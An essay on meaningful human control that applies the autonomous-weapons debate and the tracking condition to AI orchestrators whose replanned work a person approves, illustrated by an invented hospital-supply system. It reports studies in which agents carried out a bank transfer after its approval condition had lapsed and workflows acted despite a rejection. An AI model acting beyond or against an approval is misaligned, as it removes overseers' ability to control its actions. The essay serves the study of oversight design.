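# Meaningful human control, from autonomous weapons to AI systems that replan under human approval

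## An AI system that replans, and the person who approves each plan

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should direct what an automated system does and be able to answer for it, and that placing a person somewhere in the process is not enough to ensure this. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Philosophers later developed it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns whether a system's behaviour responds to the right human reasons and to the facts, and tracing concerns whether some person understands the system and can answer for it. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) follow the phrase from weapons to self-driving cars, decision-support software and care robots, and acknowledge that exactly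 what it requires remains an open question.

The idea of meaningful human control is now also relevant to software that makes a plan, carries it out and then makes another. Organisations that use such software can have a person approve each new plan before it runs. Whether that person has meaningful control over the system depends a good deal on what happens after they approve or reject a plan.

### How the planning loop works

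A composed AI system is a set of AI services that carry out a larger task together, each doing one job such as forecasting demand, searching catalogues or placing orders. A component called the orchestrator co-ordinates them. Business software used to join services with a fixed workflow, in which an engineer set their order in advance. In the newer design that *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) describes, the orchestrator receives a high-level goal and works out, while running, which services to call and under what conditions. No engineer has read the sequence of calls before it happens, so anyone who wants to check it in advance has to check the plan.

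*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which a plan is a list of steps. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. An agent here is an AI program that can act, for instance by operating a web browser. When a user wants a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the orchestrator produces a two-step plan in which a browsing agent gathers the papers and a coding agent writes the file.

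*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026), by researchers at the German software company SAP, simulates the same idea at the scale of a large firm. Its planner chooses among up to 200 specialist agents in fields such as procurement and supply chain. The planner retrieves a short summary of every agent, then full descriptions of the few it selects, and produces a graph showing which steps depend on the results of others. A validation step checks the graph for faults such as circular dependencies before anything runs. A separate executor then sends out each step once its prerequisites are complete, often several at once. A language model grades each reply as good enough to continue, worth retrying with an amended request, or bad enough to interrupt the plan.

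Because plans go stale, the orchestrator also has to monitor the work. In Magentic-One, the earlier Microsoft system from which Magentic-UI descends, the orchestrator answers a fixed set of questions on every pass, including whether the work is moving forward. A counter rises each time the answer is no. According to *Magentic-One* (2024), once the counter passes a threshold, the orchestrator revises the plan and starts again. The SAP design has a further trigger, a limit on the executor's agent calls. When the executor reaches the limit, work pauses at a checkpoint and a replanner decides whether the plan needs changing. The replanner can edit the rest of the graph and keep completed work, or make a new plan if the job now needs different agents. Software also checks for more urgent work at this checkpoint, and no person takes part, though the design would not prevent a company from adding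 one.

The SAP researchers also tested a rival design, ReAct, in which one model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Both designs did well with fewer than ten agents and worse with 200. The agents were mock-ups, and Dhanyamraju and colleagues do not claim that either system is ready for production. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates planning first as better for long tasks, because it takes fewer calls to a language model, but weaker when something unexpected happens. Planning first also gives a reviewer a full plan to read, which ReAct does not produce.

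A replanning cycle is one round of planning, execution and monitoring. Each cycle depends on earlier ones because each new plan starts from what the last one has already done. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) uses the word trajectory for the whole run of decisions and results that these cycles produce. The trajectory matters for oversight because, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, some failures take shape only across many actions, even when the stakes of each action are low.

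### The approval gate

The approval gate is the point between two cycles where a human reviewer must accept the next plan before it runs. Baum and colleagues argue that checking every small action of an agent defeats the purpose of having one, while checking the totals afterwards is too coarse to prevent harm. Reviewing each plan is less detailed than checking every action, but it happens earlier than checking the totals.

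Magentic-UI shows the user its plan as a list of steps in ordinary sentences. The user can edit the list, ask for a new one with comments, or accept it, and nothing runs until they accept. If the orchestrator later needs a new plan, it returns to the planning stage and the user has to approve again. Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary sentences because users would struggle to understand a plan written as a computer program, even though a program could express far more. As a result, the reviewer reads a summary. For example, the step "find the latest papers" stands for a long run of clicks and searches that the plan does not list.

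Microsoft's researchers therefore added a second check, the action guard, to Magentic-UI. It works while the system carries out a plan. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling a page. For actions labelled maybe, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. Accepting a plan therefore doesn't authorize every action it might involve.

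Elsewhere, one approval covers much more, including choices that have not yet arisen when the researcher gives it. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran measurements on a real instrument that identifies chemicals, in a Toronto laboratory. Before the campaign, a researcher approved a single set of limits covering the objective, the instrument method, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's execution separately, and the software refused a request made before then. After that, the agent chose, submitted and interpreted measurements without asking again, although the researcher could stop it at any time. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

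About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher even changed its limits, raising the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum was entered directly in the campaign record, outside the approval procedure. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their architecture.

A system can also act on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats an approval as something with a version, a set of permitted actions, a set of forbidden effects and conditions under which it holds, and tests whether software respects all of these. In one test with simulated banking tools, the approval covered a transfer only if a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment went through first, so the transfer no longer met the condition,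 but it still went ahead in all four runs with each of three language models. The runs were few and the setting was artificial, but the test isolates the problem well.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an interface in which a request for approval freezes the action with all its details, so that what runs after approval is exactly what the approver saw. The agent may do other work while it waits for an answer. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reasons for it. Magentic-UI instead responds to a rejected plan by offering another, and this continues until the user accepts one.

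Deng and colleagues tested whether rejecting an action stops it. They took public workflows made with n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, and ran each one twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Of 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 55 held back the protected action after a rejection and four carried it out. Three of those four never checked whether the answer was yes or no, and one of the three published a social media post despite the rejection. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved". The researchers had picked workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so the share of four in 59 is a poor guide to software in general, but the results show that a workflow can include an approval step that has no control over the action it is meant to protect.

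CrewAI, a framework for running agents, had the opposite fault. After a pause, it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, even though the record of each approval survived. It blocked the protected action after all 672 rejections. Fixing the scheduling code restored every missing action.

Replanning complicates this, because the system has to do something after a reviewer rejects a new plan. It could halt, propose another plan, or continue with its current one, and the rejection has a different effect in each case.

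### Why weapons diplomats came first

Philosophers had argued about control and moral responsibility for centuries before anyone built an AI system that needs a person to approve each plan. Diplomats asked the narrower question of how much human involvement is enough when a machine uses force.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explains in a position paper that readings from the surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. A remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person still makes the targeting decisions, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026.

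International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Each duty requires judgement about a particular situation, and the ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. The user's ignorance of the time, place and target is therefore a legal problem as well as a moral one.

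It can also create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a clinic. The commander could not have foreseen it, the programmer did not know the clinic existed, and the manufacturer had met every specification. There may be nobody to blame, although many people contributed. Abbink and colleagues treat such gaps as a risk of AI systems generally. A system may act faster than a person can intervene, or in ways its designers cannot explain.

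States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Abbink and colleagues give three reasons why many states readily adopted the language of control. It left room for some autonomous functions, which a ban would not, people without technical training could understand it, and it spared negotiators from defining autonomy, which they had long failed to agree on. Once "control" was the agreed word, somebody had to define what it required, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to is involved but hardly in control. The same doubt applies to a person who presses "accept" on each plan an AI system proposes.

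### An invented example: medicines for a group of hospitals

In this invented example, a composed AI system supplies medicines to a group of hospitals. A forecasting service estimates what each hospital will use, a search service finds stock and suppliers, a purchasing service places the orders, and an orchestrator makes the overall plan. The figures below do not come from a real deployment, but the system's parts have real or simulated counterparts in the systems from Microsoft and SAP.

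The orchestrator makes a new plan every 4 hours, or 6 times a day. Each plan has 40 steps. One step might be to move 200 vials of an antibiotic from one hospital to another by the evening. That step takes seven or eight service calls to check the stock at both hospitals, reserve the vials, book a van, update the inventories and so on. The whole plan takes about 300 calls. The reviewer sees the 40 steps but not the individual calls.

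The reviewer has 10 minutes for each plan, or 15 seconds a step. If the screen also listed the calls, 10 minutes would allow two seconds for each. The reviewer can accept or reject the plan but not edit it, and the orders that follow from an accepted plan need no further approval. If they reject it, the old plan keeps running, so deliveries continue on the basis of a forecast at least four hours old. The reviewer has to judge the new plan against that alternative.

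Three reviewers cover the day in eight-hour shifts, with two plans per shift. In five days the system makes 30 plans, with 1,200 steps and roughly 9,000 calls in all. Each reviewer sees 10 of those plans, or 400 steps. Suppose every plan moves a few boxes of the same drug from a small hospital to a large one. Each reviewer would see a third of these transfers, in separate ten-minute reviews.

Somebody has accepted every new plan that this system carries out. Which requirements of meaningful human control does that approval meet?

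## 2013 to 2016: Article 36 and human control over each attack

In 2013 Article 36 made the earliest demand for meaningful human control, calling for it "over individual attacks". The demand concerned how much one human decision could cover, and much of the later argument was about the phrase "individual attacks". For software that replans, the equivalent question is how much a single approval may cover.

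The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 a minister promised the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be legal if somebody could show that the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted the two statements. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so the minister's promise meant little until the government explained what else a person had to do.

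Article 36 proposed three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan an attack must have information about the target area, the aims, the likely effects and why the system suggested a particular object. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. Article 36 added that control stops being meaningful when one weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration.

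In November 2013, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* presented these ideas to the diplomats in Geneva, using a weapon that armies already had as an example. A commander fires a sensor-fused shell over a chosen area, where its sensors search for something like the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. But a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine. The commander can't choose the target after firing, so control depends on how well the programmed description fits real targets, how small the search area is and how long the search lasts. If the area is small enough and the time short enough, the commander can know what else is there.

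### Two premises and a button

By April 2016 Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, had reduced the case for meaningful human control to two premises in a background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. If both are true, some human control is necessary and it has to be substantial. Moyes called control that meets this threshold "meaningful", but he did not specify exactly how much control that requires.

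The second premise, which Article 36 (2015) had already pressed on the British government, is the one that bears on the approval gate. The reviewer in the hospital example has 40 sentences to read and may refuse, and so is better off than the person with the button, who knows only that a light has come on. But the premise concerns what the person understands, so a reviewer who accepts a plan unread is in much the same position as the person with the button, however good the text on the screen. Researchers only later ran experiments on what reviewers notice.

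### Why the law counts in attacks

The words "individual attacks" tie the demand to international humanitarian law. Moyes started from the point that this law addresses only human beings, quoting the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who had said so at an ICRC meeting in 2014. A shell that searches for engine heat runs a process rather than applying the rule about military objectives, and a commander has to anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful.

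That judgement applies to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the objective, choose the means, and hold back or cancel the attack in certain circumstances. The objective must be specific and offer a military advantage at the time. Moyes concluded that a person must judge each attack on a specific objective in the circumstances of the moment, and must have enough control over the machine to act on that judgement. A machine therefore may not set its own objective or go from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement. Programming the judgement in beforehand doesn't satisfy the rules, because they apply case by case. The argument applies however capable the machine is, because it concerns who must decide.

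Moyes accepted that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. An attack still needs some boundary in space, time or concept. Otherwise, a commander could judge a whole operation lawful on its broad expected results, even if it included individual unlawful acts. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, likewise calls for human control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

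*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, takes a different view of the law. People can make broad, policy-like decisions and rely on software to carry them out against individual targets, and in some circumstances attackers may meet their legal duties that way. The disagreement is over whether a decision about a class of targets, made in advance, counts as judging each one. Both sides accept that people must cancel or suspend an attack if the circumstances change. That duty gets harder to meet the longer the software runs without anyone looking, which suggests that a decision about a class can stand in for individual judgement only over a short period.​

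Moyes did not claim that existing law tightly limits what counts as a single attack, and the law doesn't define where one attack ends. If a weapon strikes the vehicles of one group inside a small area that the commander knows, a single judgement may be reasonable. As the group spreads over a wider area, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle, until a single judgement means very little. The law sets no point at which that happens.

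He thought the main danger of autonomy was that states with weapons that can keep finding targets would be tempted to call a longer and wider series of strikes "an attack" and judge it only once. They would still be following the rule that a person judges each attack, but each judgement would cover more strikes. The same problem weakens the reviews that states carry out on new weapons, since the weapon under review may change what the test means. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called for an explicit duty of human control so that those reviews would have a fixed standard.

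### When the plan grows instead of the attack

Article 36 was writing about weapons, and international humanitarian law doesn't apply to a hospital's orders. The structure of Article 36's argument still carries over by inference, with some force, because whoever configures the software can decide how much one plan covers.

If the hospital group lengthens the replanning cycle from 4 hours to 24 and the steps grow in proportion, the reviewer still has 10 minutes.

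| | 4-hour cycle | 24-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in each plan | 40 | 240 |
| Service calls in each plan, roughly | 300 | 1,800 |
| Review time for each step | 15 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Approvals each day | 6 | 1 |
| Total review time each day | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |

The system does the same work each day in both cases, and the rule "a person approves every cycle" still holds, but people spend a sixth as much time checking that work. To restore 15 seconds a step, the group would have to give the reviewer an hour, and planning daily would then save no staff time.

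One advantage of the daily plan is that a single reviewer now has all of a day's transfers between hospitals in the same document, whereas three shifts used to share them. But at 2.5 seconds a step, the reviewer is unlikely to know the total unless the software calculates it.

The plan can also expand in ways other than time. The group could add hospitals to it. It could also keep 40 steps and make each one broader, so that "keep all sites stocked with antibiotics until Friday" replaces twenty separate transfers. The reviewer would still have 15 seconds a step but would know much less about what each step involved. Moyes wanted the same boundaries of space, time and concept around an attack.

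He argues that area and duration matter because they affect how well a commander can predict a weapon's effects, which depends partly on the weapon but more on how it interacts with its surroundings. A larger area contains more that the commander doesn't know about. Over a longer time, people and objects enter or leave in ways nobody could anticipate, and the commander's own intentions may change after the launch. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land, so comparisons of size hold only between environments of equal complexity. The ICRC later proposed limits on duration and area for the same reason.

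In the hospital group, a ward may close at noon, a supplier may recall a batch, or the managers may decide that one hospital should hold a reserve for an expected outbreak. After such a change, a 4-hour plan is out of date for at most a few hours, while a 24-hour plan could be out of date for most of a day.

### How long can an AI agent work alone?

The temptation to lengthen the cycle will probably grow as AI agents manage longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed by how long human experts need, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR publishes figures for 50 and 80 per cent. Before an update in November 2026, METR's chart showed the horizon lately doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's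 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The move from a 4-hour to a 24-hour cycle is a sixfold increase, and at this rate the horizon would grow that much in a little over ten months.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can finish, mostly in software, not how long anyone can safely leave the agent alone. At the 50 per cent horizon, METR expects the agent to fail half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff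 found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Deciding which hospital can spare its last box of a drug may be more like that task than like fixing a program that an automatic test can check.

Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 24 hours might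 really be 10 hours or 55. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts that the trend describes ordinary work at all, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

Even a perfect measure of the software's ability would not make its plans easier to review. In 2013 Article 36 warned that claims of greater sophistication would let weapons run "over ever wider areas for longer periods of time". A hospital manager who wanted daily plans could use METR's curve to make a similar argument. The curve might show that the software can produce a good 24-hour plan, but it doesn't show whether a pharmacist can judge the plan's 240 steps in ten minutes.

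### The four elements, tried on the hospital example

Moyes listed four elements of control: the technology, the information the user has, timely judgement and intervention, and accountability. In 2017 Article 36 added questions that a weapon reviewer could ask about each element. The questions have no pass mark, so how well the hospital system does on them is a matter of judgement.

A predictable technology responds in expected ways, a reliable one seldom fails and does no unacceptable harm when it does, and a transparent one makes sense to the people who use it in practice. The hospital group could test its forecasting service against past demand. The orchestrator is harder to predict, and the reviewer can't see the calls it will make. Reliability also depends on how the system handles a rejection. Continuing with the old plan may be the safest fallback for routine deliveries but a poor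 one during a recall.

Approving a plan can't make the technology predictable, so somebody has to establish that it is predictable before the first plan and again whenever the parts change. For weapons, Article 36 wanted a new review when existing components were combined in a new configuration, and warned that a software change could fundamentally alter how people exercise control. By the same reasoning, the hospital group should retest the whole system if the supplier of the forecasting service replaces its model, even if the reviewer's screen looks the same.

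**Accurate information** requires the user to understand the aim, the technology and the setting. In the example, the reviewer knows the general aim and sees that 200 vials will move by evening, but the screen doesn't show why the system chose that hospital as the source or how much stock will remain there. The 2013 paper called for such a reason for every suggested target. The example also has a counterpart to the school bus. If one ward starts hoarding a drug, its orders rise, and a forecasting service that uses orders as a sign of need would predict a shortage that doesn't exist.

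Moyes accepted that many people and systems may supply the information, as long as it comes together at some point where somebody can make an informed judgement. In the hospital system, that point is the ten-minute review. Showing the remaining stock beside each transfer would help the reviewer more than listing every call.

**Timely judgement and possible intervention.** The approval gate does well on timely judgement, because a person takes a positive action shortly before the plan runs, while the information is fresh. Philosophers later disputed whether a person must always decide so close to the event. After approval, the reviewer has almost no power. Article 36 asked what a system reports back while it runs, and whether the commander can deactivate it or change its parameters. The reviewer in the example cannot deactivate the system or change its parameters.

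Some weapons also can't be stopped after use, such as a bullet once it is fired. But Moyes tied the need for intervention to the length of operation, because information goes out of date. A person could usefully stop a plan that sends out vans for four hours at many points. A stop button that works during the cycle would satisfy more of this element than a second reviewer at the approval step.

The gate supplies only part of accountability, a record of who accepted each plan. Moyes expected an investigation to start with the person who made the decision, but he wanted accountability to extend to the people who build and maintain the technology and those who supply the information. In the example, somebody chose the ten-minute limit and somebody decided that the reviewer couldn't edit a plan. If a hospital runs out of antibiotics, a log that names only the reviewer would direct attention to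 the person with the least influence over either choice.

The elements also affect one another. Article 36 pointed out that a weapon with a broad description of its targets may need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter running time than one with a narrow description. This suggests that the less the hospital group's reviewer can see of how the orchestrator works, the shorter each cycle should be.

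### The quarrel over "meaningful"

Critics complained that the word "meaningful" was vague. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) made the most careful early version of this complaint in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wrote that without a clear definition, the phrase risked becoming "an empty platitude" that appeared to settle the hard questions while leaving them open, and that governments might then base bad policy on it.

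Horowitz and Scharre tried to define meaningful human control by looking at the weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and depends on sensors and computers for all the information. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a person pressing a button for each one. People set the rules, switch the system on and supervise it. Horowitz and Scharre counted all of this as meaningful control and rejected any definition that would exclude it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning experts, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" and a way to abort every attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that, by that standard, people have lacked control since at least the catapult.

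Their own definition has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure the action is lawful; and designers test the weapon and armed forces train its operators, so that control is effective. An operator may rely on other people's decisions, as a pilot does when bombing a target that lawyers and planners have approved, but may not trust those decisions blindly.

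The hospital reviewer could meet this standard more easily than Article 36's, because the reviewer may rely on the engineers who tested the forecasting service and on the managers who set the limits on orders. It would still matter whether the reviewer's decision is informed, and in the 24-hour version that is hard to believe. Horowitz and Scharre also left open the level at which control should apply. The commander who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack and the engineer who designs the weapon all exercise some control. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had noticed a similar problem in 2014, when people were repeating "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear what the human was meant to control. A company that advertises human control over its AI system can leave the same thing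 unclear.

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lists safeguards such as realistic testing, training, time limits on operation and clear procedures for switching functions off. Horowitz and Scharre reproduce the list, much of which overlaps with Article 36's elements. The directive's wording differs from "meaningful human control" in that "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the situation, and "judgment" can refer to a decision made long before the weapon fires.

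Moyes replied that changing the adjective would solve nothing, because appropriate, effective, sufficient or necessary control would be just as vague until somebody spelled out what it required. He preferred "meaningful" because it was general, whereas "appropriate" depended on context, and because it suggested something human and not merely administrative. Article 36 later called the word a placeholder. It also explained that it put control ahead of judgement because control is the means by which a person's judgement affects what the machine does. The four workflows that went ahead despite a rejection had human judgement but lacked this control.

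Moyes is persuasive about the adjective, but he doesn't give a threshold. His elements can be used to show that a 24-hour plan leaves less control than a 4-hour one, but not whether 15 seconds a step is enough. Governments still took an interest in human control, which at least nine states mentioned at the 2014 meeting of experts in Geneva and at least 27 in 2015, by the count of Human Rights Watch and IHRC. They usually called it meaningful, appropriate or effective. But its content was still "far from settled", even among supporters, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*.

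### What Article 36 asks for now

In 2014, Article 36 wanted states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement (Article 36, 2014). It now campaigns for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and ensure meaningful human control over the rest (Article 36, *Autonomous Weapons*). It sets out this position most fully in *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), which it sent to the UN Secretary-General.

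The submission proposes a ban on systems that target people directly, on the grounds that harming people as a result of machine processing is dehumanising. For other systems, users would have to understand what triggers the use of force, evaluate the place where they intend to use it, and limit how long and over what area the system runs. States would also prohibit any system that made these duties impossible to meet. Existing missile defences would remain legal, since their operators can understand them and control where and when they run. Article 36 says single countries have repeatedly blocked results under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so it wants negotiations in a forum where no single country can do so.

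The submission also proposes that states regulate processes instead of objects. The same armed drone may be under an operator's direct control one day and take its targets from a separate computer the next, and it is part of an autonomous weapon system only in the second arrangement. Composed AI systems can change in the same way. A purchasing service that waits for a pharmacist's order becomes part of a quite different system when an orchestrator sends the orders, even if its code stays the same. For such a system, the duty to limit duration and area would cap how much one plan could cover, which a rule requiring approval of every plan does not do.

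## 2018 to 2022: the tracking condition, or whose reasons the system answers to

Article 36's four elements help to compare arrangements, but they don't explain what makes an arrangement count as control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offers an explanation. It takes a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and extends it to actions they carry out through machines.

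They thought governments and engineers had agreed on a principle without a theory, and so couldn't tell which laws or designs followed from it. They started from weapons but wanted their account to cover any activity that puts life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy at stake. They gave health care as an example, so the account also covers the supply of medicines. They did not discuss software that replans or people who approve its plans, so applying the account to the hospital group takes some inference.

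Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave two reasons why a person's presence in a process is not enough. The person may be able to influence some parts of the process while other parts matter more morally, or may lack the information or the options to make a difference. The reviewer in the hospital example can only accept or reject.

### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as brain processes or upbringing. Incompatibilists hold that responsibility would require a special power to escape those causes. Some believe that humans have this power, and others conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that responsibility doesn't require it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory without claiming to settle the debate. If responsibility depended on a power that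 only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might automatically end responsibility for it. A compatibilist can instead ask whether the people and machines together work in the right way.

The theory they chose comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Fischer and Ravizza call the process of deciding that leads to an action its "mechanism". A person has guidance control over the action if this mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. The ownership requirement became the tracing condition, and responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition.

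A mechanism is responsive to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and change what the person does. A person with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but still be unable to. The mechanism behind their decision recognises the reason but can't change what they do. A powerful drug or direct manipulation of the brain can also break the link between reasons and action.

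Fischer and Ravizza use the other scenarios to find out what the actual mechanism is like, and they don't require the person to be able to bring about a different outcome. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a clean room might be working or might have a dead battery, and the difference is whether it would sound if there were smoke.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven moved from one person's mind to a system by drawing on philosophers who argue that thinking can extend into tools and surroundings. On this view, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act. The whole, including the operators, the machine and the interface between them, has to behave in ways that vary with human reasons, however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

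### Nozick's two conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a sharper statement of "responsive" and took it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick was trying to improve on the old idea that knowledge is true, justified belief. They illustrate the problem with that idea using a Wimbledon final, an example adapted from another philosopher. You watch Federer come close to beating Nadal and go to the kitchen for coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to last year's final between the same two players. You come back, see Federer serve for the match, assume that he has won and turn off the television. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and justified, but you didn't know that he had won.

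Nozick's explanation is that your belief did not depend on the facts in the right way. Besides truth and belief, he required two conditionals to hold, where P is the thing believed.

- If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe P.

The viewer fails the first condition. If Federer had lost after the rain, the viewer would still have believed that he won. These conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, so a record of correct beliefs can't establish them. A reviewer whose screen shows yesterday's stock figure is in the same position as the viewer if today's figure happens to match.

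The same test applies to methods of gathering information. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to tell whether children are near a target. The system should report children if they are present and should not report any if they are absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not demand perfection, nor did they rule out machine learning for giving only probable outputs. In practice, somebody has to set a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose.

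Their tracking condition applies this idea twice, so the system must follow the relevant facts and must also follow and act on the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

A system can meet one half of this demand and fail the other. The hospital group's software might count every vial correctly but keep moving stock out of a hospital after the managers have decided to hold a reserve there. Or it might follow their decision but use a wrong stock count.

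Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. A log of accepted plans can't demonstrate that. If the reviewer accepts 30 plans in a row, the log doesn't show whether all 30 were good or the reviewer would have accepted anything. Somebody would have to find out what the reviewer does with a bad plan.

### A wolf, a husky and some snow

Their clearest example of a right answer that comes from the wrong property is an image classifier trained on labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the system learned to look for snow. It classifies new photographs very accurately as long as they follow the same pattern, but it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf.

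To track wolves, the classifier would have to answer "wolf" for a wolf and something else for a husky across a wide variety of settings, including snow and green vegetation. In familiar settings, its answers can't show whether it is detecting wolves or snow, because the two appear together.

The same thing can happen with medicines. A forecasting service that mistakes one ward's hoarding for need is responding to how much the ward orders, which usually goes together with need, as snow did with wolves. The reviewer can make a similar mistake. If good plans are usually neatly laid out, with plausible quantities, a tired reviewer may come to accept plans because they have those features. The reviewer's decisions would be correct until a harmful plan had them too.

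### Whose reasons, and how far from the action?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left their definition open about whose reasons the system should follow, as long as those reasons belong to human beings. A system can be under meaningful human control without following its operator, if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules that a public authority has set, even if the passenger would prefer otherwise.

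The tracking condition bears on the dispute about whether a person must decide shortly before each attack. Some scholars had insisted on this, but Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they plan an operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with him that control doesn't have to be close in space and time to its effects, but doubted that existing procedures would be enough for future weapons. On their view, an approval gate just before a plan runs adds to control only if it makes the system more responsive to reasons than it would be without the gate.

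Tracking also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. But deciding which reasons are "relevant" still requires a moral judgement about whose reasons should count and how closely the system must follow them. They suggest that a robot in health care should be more responsive to a person's distress than one in a shop. By the same reasoning, a way of approving plans that is adequate for office stationery may not be adequate for antibiotics.

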